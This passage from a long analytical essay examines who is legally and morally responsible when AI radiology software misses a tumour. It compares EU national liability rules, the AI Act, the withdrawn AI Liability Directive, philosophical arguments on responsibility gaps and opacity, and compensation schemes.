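| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
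| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose, and who had therefore done two unpopular things, overriding the program and giving an unusual treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the program's effect more clearly. In the 2020 survey, a doctor who gave the standard dose on the program's advice scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave it against that advice. The difference was 0.42 in the later American sample, 0.30 among German adults and 0.24 among German physicians, though this last difference could be due to chance.

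Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability rules do not necessarily deter doctors from using AI. The German physicians are the most relevant group for Europe, since German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians rated all four decisions highly, which should reassure doctors more than patients. However, they came from only four academic hospitals and judged a single case about a drug dose. Misreading a medical image is a different kind of mistake, and an expert in a real case would examine the image itself.

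An American team led by Michael Bernstein studied cases closer to the missed tumour. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

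When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Participants may have thought the AI was almost infallible until they saw its error rate. An expert in a real case should therefore give the program's rates of both misses and false alarms, and explain how well it detects the kind of abnormality at issue.

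The team's 2026 follow-up tested whether a radiologist's workflow also affects blame. It used the same hypothetical case as the earlier study, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. According to AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 mock jurors found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC adds that it is unknown whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as in version A.

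European judges should be wary of adopting these attitudes, which come largely from American lay people. But the attitudes do show that a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has an incentive to follow every alarm, even an implausible one, which would lead to more unnecessary scans. Courts can weaken that incentive by accepting a recorded and medically sound reason for disagreement.

### The hospital's own duties

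The hospital decides how radiologists and software work together, so it may be at fault even if every radiologist did their best. In version B, the software clears the film and no human reads it, so no radiologist can be blamed. The patient would argue that a careful hospital would not have used the software that way. In version C, the software orders the queue, and the patient would argue that nobody checked the films at the bottom.

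Before buying a program, a careful hospital checks whether the manufacturer offers it for the intended use and tested it on similar patients and equipment, and looks separately at the results for small tumours. Testing the program on the hospital's own films, including some with known cancers, would reveal many problems before they could hurt anyone.

Staff need to know which abnormalities the software tends to miss and what information it lacks, such as the patient's smoking history. A single lecture on automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The hospital can do more by having radiologists record an opinion before they see the software's mark. If the hospital gives them too little time to disagree with the software, it can hardly blame them alone for missing something.

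After installation, the hospital must watch for drift, for example by re-reading samples as described earlier, and stop using the program if the results become unsafe. Pinsent Masons also advises hospitals to document how they connect software to their other systems. Those records could later show whether an image reached the program complete and under the right name.

The AI Act contains similar duties. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor its operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. A national court could treat a breach of these duties as evidence of carelessness. In Germany, breaching a law meant to protect individuals can itself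 be a ground for liability, but it is still open whether Article 26 is such a law.

Since these duties apply to medical devices only from August 2028, a hospital sued over an earlier error could argue that the legislators deliberately gave it more time. This is a good defence for new administrative duties, such as keeping logs for six months, but not for following the instructions and training staff, which careful hospitals did long before the AI Act. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices already requires both. Even full compliance with the AI Act would not prove that the hospital was careful, because medical law may require more for a particular patient.

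It is less clear whether a hospital is liable for its software as it is for its radiologists. Under the German Civil Code, a hospital is responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform its contracts. The rule does not directly cover software, which is not a person and cannot be careless. Some German scholars would extend it to AI, arguing that a hospital should not reduce its liability by replacing a radiologist with a program. This argument is strongest in version B. Until courts or legislators accept it, the patient must find a human failure in how the hospital chose, set up or supervised the software.

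### Would prompt detection have saved the patient?

Even a patient who proves carelessness must show that it caused the harm. Suppose that 70% of patients with this kind of tumour survive if a doctor finds it promptly, but only 45% survive if the diagnosis comes late. Suppose also that prompt detection harms nobody. Of 100 patients with a late diagnosis:

- 45 survive despite the delay;
- 25 die but would have lived with a prompt diagnosis;
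- 30 die and would have died anyway.

If the patient in the invented case dies, the family does not know whether prompt detection would have saved the patient. It would have prevented 25 of the 55 deaths, so the chance is about 45%.

Italian civil courts ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm, and Sweden's patient insurance uses a similar test. The family's claim for the death fails under both because the probability that the breach caused it is only 45%, although Italian courts can sometimes award separate compensation for a lost chance. A small difference in the medical evidence could change the result. If late survival were 39% instead of 45%, the probability of causation would be 31 in 61, or about 51%, and the family could recover the whole loss.

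A German judge must normally be convinced to a practical degree of certainty that the breach caused the injury. A 45% chance that it did is far too low, and even 70% would probably not be enough. If the error was gross, however, the court presumes the causal link, and the hospital would have to prove that the patient would have died anyway, which it cannot do by showing a 55% chance of death.

Misreading an ambiguous X-ray is seldom a gross error in German law, so the patient's lawyer might argue instead that the doctor failed to order a necessary examination. Under Section 630h, the court also presumes causation if that examination would probably have shown something so serious that ignoring it would have been a gross error. The family could succeed if the patient's symptoms called for a CT scan whatever the X-ray showed, and the scan would have revealed the tumour. They would need evidence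 that the doctor should have ordered the scan anyway, because courts do not let patients relabel every misread X-ray as a missing examination.

French courts treat the lost chance as a loss in its own right and award a corresponding share of the damage. With a total loss of €200,000, the family would receive about €91,000. The following table compares the rules, assuming the same loss and a proven breach in all 55 deaths:

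| Rule | Each family receives | All 55 families receive |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (Italy, Sweden) | €0 | €0 |
| Practical certainty (Germany, ordinary error) | €0 | €0 |
| Presumed causal link (Germany, gross error) | €200,000 | €11 million |
| Loss of chance (France) | About €91,000 | €5 million |

The delays caused 25 deaths and a loss of €5 million. Only the French rule makes hospitals pay that amount. But it awards the wrong sum in every case, because 25 families receive less than half of what they lost and 30 receive money for a death that the hospital did not cause. Since nobody can tell the two groups apart, the rule still seems fairer than giving all 55 families nothing. The rule also gives hospitals a financial reason to prevent delays that usually make no difference but sometimes kill.

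If an expert says that the delay reduced the patient's chance of survival from 70% to 45%, a court might award 25% of the loss, or €50,000 of €200,000. That would be too little for a patient who has died, because the 25% is calculated over all patients, including the 45 in 100 who survive despite the delay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules. It would have covered claims against both the makers of AI and its users, such as hospitals. The presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive help patients only in claims against manufacturers and the other businesses it makes liable.

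Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the maker or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, if the claimant had a plausible case and had first made a reasonable attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The second part was a presumption about causation. If a hospital ignored the instructions for its software, for example, and this probably influenced the result, the court could have presumed that the hospital's fault led to the result. The claimant would still have had to prove that the result caused the damage. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link between the fault and the result.

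The presumption would have helped patients less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose a hospital failed to test its program after replacing a scanner, and the program then missed the tumour. The claimant would no longer have needed to prove that the missing test led to the wrong result, but would still have had to prove that the wrong result caused the patient's death, even if the chance of survival had been only 45%. The proposal's preamble also excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision. The patient in version A would probably have gained nothing, while patients in versions B and C might have benefited.

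The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead blamed the member states. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports him as saying that the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council was very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

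Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable for harm in the same way as the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which do not apply yet, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones.

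Kokalari's argument does not address compensation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act can punish a violation without compensating the victim. Van Sparrentak's comparison does not address compensation in the case of hospitals either. The new Product Liability Directive already treats software makers much like the makers of phone chargers, so the remaining gap concerns people and organisations that use AI carelessly.

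In medicine, national law fills part of that gap. German patients already benefit from presumptions about gross errors and controllable risks, and Italian hospitals must prove that they provided proper care. An EU rule would matter more in countries where patients have to prove everything. Its disclosure duty could be useful even in Germany, where courts seldom order a party to disclose its files.

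A revived proposal might not focus on such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, was interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) and linked the renewed demands to recent incidents in which AI agents caused trouble outside the companies testing them. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act to cover testing and development. Rules written for those incidents would do little for a patient whose radiologist accepted a wrong AI result, unless the new text dropped the old exclusion for AI that only advises a human.

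## Who is morally responsible for an AI error in care?

Several people usually share moral responsibility for an AI error in care, though in some cases nobody deserves blame. Liability law mainly determines who pays, but patients may also want to know who did wrong and who owes them an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be morally responsible for the mistakes of software that learns, and whether doctors may rely on programs they cannot understand.

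### Blame, answerability and repair

A person can be responsible for a harm in at least three ways. They may deserve blame because they did wrong without a good excuse. They may be answerable, which means they owe others an account of what they did and why. They may also have a duty to repair the harm, usually by paying. A guest who slips and breaks a vase doesn't deserve blame, but should still say what happened and perhaps offer to replace the vase.

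These responsibilities can fall on different people. In version A, a radiologist reads the patient's film with the software's "normal" mark in view and misses the tumour. Suppose the radiologist read the film carefully, and most competent colleagues would have made the same mistake in the same position. Suppose a manager had also raised the program's limit from 5 to 10 to reduce false alarms, although the manufacturer had warned that many small tumours score in between. The manager then deserves most of the blame. The radiologist is still answerable for the report, having signed it, because nobody else can say what the radiologist saw on the film. The hospital should compensate the patient, since it ran the service, benefited from it and can insure against such losses.

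If the manager had followed the manufacturer's advice, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The radiologist and the hospital would still owe the patient an explanation, and the hospital might still have a duty to pay.

### Does learning software leave a responsibility gap?

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four premises:

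1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
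3. With a learning machine, nobody meets the condition. The programmer did not write the rules it follows and cannot read them in the network, and the operator cannot predict what it will do. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on its surroundings, and it has to make errors in order to learn.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

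Matthias concludes that society faces a growing number of harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. The program is meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist, so nobody can require an expert to check every result. In Matthias's view, the programmer has done everything possible and is not responsible for the error either.

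The third premise fits programs that keep learning after installation better than it fits most X-ray software. A program that changes only with updates gives the same film the same score every time. Nobody could have foreseen this patient's score without running the program, but the manufacturer could measure how often it misses tumours. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will work in a given case. That seems too quick, because a hospital that knows the miss rate can estimate how many tumours the program will miss in a year. This is enough to decide whether to accept the risk, even without knowing which patients will be affected.

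One objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that whoever deploys the software knowingly accepts its errors. Matthias partly anticipates this, conceding that a manufacturer may be responsible for failing to warn of a danger and that society sometimes chooses a risky technology for its benefits. A hospital that knowingly accepts the errors is answerable for them and may have to repair the harm, but this alone does not make it blameworthy, because accepting a known risk is wrong only if the risk is unjustified. For example, a hospital does nothing wrong by using software that misses fewer tumours than its radiologists did, if it has no better option.

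Another objection is that the gap is really responsibility shared among many people. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one of her examples, the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see. Clinical AI is similar. The manufacturer chose the training data, the hospital set the limit, and the radiologist read the film. None of them controlled the whole process, but each can be responsible for the part they controlled.

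This objection explains most cases, but not all. Suppose the manufacturer tested its program on every common scanner, the hospital bought a new scanner model, and a technician checked it on 50 films without finding a problem. Each of them took reasonable care, but they still missed a tumour. Nobody deserves blame for that, even if the responsibility is divided among them.

A gap in blame thus remains, but it is much narrower than Matthias suggests. It is also not new, since patients have always suffered harm from treatment given with due care. A greater danger is that an organisation could create such a gap for its own convenience. A hospital that never asks for a program's error rates cannot plead ignorance of them, because it could easily have found out.

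### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish describes the opposite danger, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But their instruments misled them about the water level, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a clogging pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

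Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to monitoring automatic systems, had to fly the plane themselves. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

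Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, and the argument concerns press coverage and public opinion, mostly in the United States, more than legal liability. Elish also acknowledges limits to the argument, such as the Therac-25 case, in which the press blamed the software. Investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known, and the technicians could not see that the machine had failed. A radiologist is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the image was on the screen and anyone can later point to the tumour.

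The radiologist also has more control than the Air France pilots did, because reading films is a radiologist's ordinary work, while the pilots had less than five minutes to handle a situation they had hardly practised. A radiologist who had the information, time and authority to disagree with the software but did not look properly can fairly be blamed. Blame is unfair if the hospital allowed only a few seconds per film, showed the software's mark before the radiologist had examined the film, and then called the radiologist its safeguard. Human oversight under those conditions does little for patients and mainly provides someone to blame.

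Elish also cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over their tasks. A radiologist who has relied on software for ten years may be worse at catching its mistakes than one who has just started using it. A hospital that wants radiologists to check the software has to let them practise without it.

### Does opacity excuse the doctor?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor who followed a wrong result cannot be excused on the grounds that nobody can see how the program reached it. Doctors cannot fully explain how MRI scanners work either, but they understand them well enough to be responsible for using them.

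The excuse is especially weak in version A, because the radiologist could look at the film itself. A doctor who cannot check the result has a better excuse, but is still answerable for relying on the program and should be able to say that someone had tested it on similar patients. Testing can measure how often an opaque program makes mistakes, even if no one can tell why it makes them.

Whether doctors should use such programs at all is a separate question. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning,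 until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

London concludes that accuracy proven in tests matters more than an explanation, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. But hospitals should use a program only for the exact task it was tested on. A well-known program for pneumonia patients rated people with asthma as less likely to die, which was true because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The program could therefore predict deaths under existing practice, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered those patients.

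Durán and Jongsma reach a similar view with a different argument. They point out that a program built to explain an opaque program is often opaque itself, so its explanation also needs justification. In their account, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that results do not depend on quirks of the model, the program's record in use, and expert judgment.

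They add that a justified belief does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the warning and are trying to be safe. Choosing between these options is still a human decision, and the doctor is responsible for it.

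Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because aspirin always works in the same way, while people build algorithms and many of these change as they take in new data. They add that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine a program that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the program may go on recommending surgery that those patients no longer need, and unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise afterwards.

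They also worry about value judgments hidden inside a program. A recommendation for chemotherapy may rest on the assumption that a longer life is worth more pain, and a patient who disagrees cannot see that assumption. X-ray software also contains a value judgment, because its threshold for flagging a scan depends on how many false alarms someone thought were acceptable to avoid missing one tumour. But a hospital can disclose that choice without explaining how the network works, so this objection supports openness about human decisions more than it supports a ban on opaque programs.

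The philosopher Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that testing alone is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the program is usually right but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, and she needs reasons she can weigh against what matters to her.

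London could answer that a doctor can discuss lithium with a patient without knowing how it works, by describing the benefits and side effects found in trials. But those trials compared lithium with an alternative. If the program ranks treatments for one woman and nobody knows which of her characteristics determined the ranking, her doctor may have no comparable evidence to give her. Holm's argument is therefore convincing for choices between treatments. It is less convincing for reading an X-ray, because a patient's values do not affect whether the film shows a tumour, though they matter when the patient later decides whether to have a CT scan.

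Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque programs that work autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction would favour version A over version B. It makes sense where a doctor can check the result independently, but it does little for patients if the doctor rarely checks.

### Contesting and refusing as moral rights

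Patients can question an AI system's result without understanding how the network works. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to contest AI diagnoses, and that this requires four kinds of information: what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the staff. They consider this less demanding than full explainability.

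Each kind of information could help the patient with the missed tumour, who might point out that the software never received the smoking history, that it does worse on small tumours or on people from the patient's ethnic group, or that the radiologist saw the mark before forming an opinion. A moral right to contest would also apply in version A, where the legal right to contest an automated decision normally does not. This moral right is hard to object to, because contesting a decision takes little time and may correct a mistake.

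Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons: doctors help patients to work out and act on their own values, AI systems may be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about what AI will eventually do to healthcare. The last reason is unusual because patients can hold it without thinking that the software is bad for them.

Durán and Jongsma would reply that systems offering only one option threaten patients' autonomy, but opacity itself does not. They recommend that software list several suitable treatments with their risks. Competent adults may refuse a better drug, and it would be odd to deny them the same freedom over software, even though a patient who refuses an accurate program may get a worse diagnosis.

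Refusing software can take up other people's time, because the patient still wants someone to read the film. This hardly matters in version A, where the radiologist can switch off the mark. In version B, where the software would have cleared the film alone, a radiologist has to read one more film, and the hospital should normally accept that. In version C, where the software orders the queue, the patient's place has to be decided another way. Going by date of arrival might put the patient ahead of someone with more alarming symptoms, so the right to refuse is weakest there. The hospital could offer to have a nurse rank the film instead.

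### Who should bear the cost?

Someone has to bear the cost of an AI error even if nobody deserves blame, and if the law does nothing, that person is the patient. The main alternatives are to make whoever was careless pay, to make the manufacturer or hospital pay even if they were careful, or to compensate patients from a common fund. A good rule should encourage people to prevent errors, treat patients fairly and not drive useful software out of hospitals.

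Holding only those who were careless liable seems fairest to doctors and companies, and it gives them a reason to take care. But it leaves the patients of careful doctors without compensation, and many others cannot prove what went wrong. It may also lead patients to sue the doctor simply because a defect in the software is too difficult to prove, as Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability matters*. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016.

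Wei and colleagues also use a simple model to show how liability can distort a doctor's judgment. In the model, a doctor who overrides correct advice pays for the whole loss, but one who follows wrong advice pays only a share *s* of it, either because the manufacturer pays the rest or because having followed the program makes the doctor look careful. A doctor who wants to minimise expected liability will therefore follow the program whenever its chance of being right exceeds *s* / (1 + *s*).

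Suppose the loss is €100,000 and the doctor's share is half, so that the threshold is one in three. After studying the film, a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance that the program is wrong. The expected cost of following it is 0.6 × €50,000 = €30,000, and the expected cost of overriding it is 0.4 × €100,000 = €40,000. The radiologist therefore expects to save money by following a program that is probably wrong, so a rule meant to punish carelessness can sometimes reward it. This calculation exaggerates the problem, since a doctor who overrides correct advice for a good reason is not normally liable, and German physicians in the surveys described earlier judged such doctors only slightly more harshly.

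Wei and colleagues think that explanations would restore the doctor's independence. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect this from current methods.

Making the manufacturer pay for every error, even when the product isn't defective, is attractive because the manufacturer profits from the program and can protect patients in thousands of hospitals with one improvement. But the manufacturer doesn't decide how much time radiologists have or whether anyone monitors the queue. Such broad liability might also lead to the excess of false alarms mentioned earlier.

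*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The patient would claim against a single operator, the party that controls the system and benefits from using it. If the system missed a tumour, the operator would normally be the hospital. The hospital could escape liability only for force majeure (an extraordinary event beyond its control) or perhaps if the victim had been totally reckless. It would insure itself, pass on the premiums in its prices, and recover money from the manufacturer or others if they were at fault or their product was defective.

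Bertolini sees this liability as a way to make those who benefit from AI bear its costs and to spare victims a long dispute over who caused what, not as blame. Bertolini doubts that liability rules prevent many accidents, and relies instead on safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation to prevent them. The study builds on Parliament's 2020 proposal but rejects its €2 million limit for death or injury. It also objects that the proposal could have made several operators liable at once, so that each might have had to insure against the whole loss.

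Bertolini notes in the study that the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner disagrees that strict liability would be clear and simple to apply. Bertolini also concedes that the AI Act's high-risk category does not reflect measured danger, so two similar programs could fall under different liability rules merely because only one is listed as high-risk.

Missed diagnoses raise a further difficulty. An operator can readily accept that a surgical robot caused a cut, but software that overlooks a tumour did not cause the tumour. If the hospital pays for every tumour missed with the software, it pays for many that radiologists would have missed without it. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 100 tumours a year without software, 15 of them through carelessness, and 60 with it, 10 of them through carelessness. Each miss costs a patient €200,000.

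| What the hospital pays for | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Careless misses only | €3 million | €2 million |
| Every miss if it uses AI, otherwise only careless ones | €3 million | €12 million |
| Every miss, with or without AI | €20 million | €12 million |

The software prevents 40 misses a year, but if strict liability applied only to AI, the hospital would pay €9 million more for using it. A hospital that watches its budget might therefore keep the less safe method. The law could avoid this by making the hospital liable only for the harm that the software added, but then the patient would again have to prove what a radiologist would have seen, and the system would lose the simplicity that Bertolini wants.

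The common fund in the last row of the table would compensate patients whether a person or a program made the mistake. The idea has a long history in this debate. Matthias observed that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and in 2017 the European Parliament recommended mandatory insurance and compensation mechanisms for robots, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. A fund is fair to patients because two people with the same missed tumour receive the same money. It also does not penalise hospitals for using AI.

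The fund's weakness is deterrence. If every hospital pays the same contribution, none saves money by preventing errors, and if taxpayers finance the fund, manufacturers profit while others pay for their mistakes. The fund would therefore have to charge each hospital according to its own record, as the table assumes, and recover money from manufacturers whose programs perform worse than promised. Cost is another obstacle. In the example, covering every miss without software takes €20 million instead of €3 million, though patients already bear most of that harm. Sweden's patient insurance keeps costs down by paying only for certain avoidable injuries, so experts have to judge which injuries were avoidable.

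For missed diagnoses, a fund of this kind seems better than strict liability for AI alone. It would also relieve the radiologist in version A, since patients who can get compensation without proving carelessness have less reason to accuse the nearest doctor. Doctors would also have less reason to hide what happened. The fund should still require the hospital to investigate each error and explain it to the patient, because compensation doesn't tell patients what went wrong. Patients should remain free to sue over gross carelessness.
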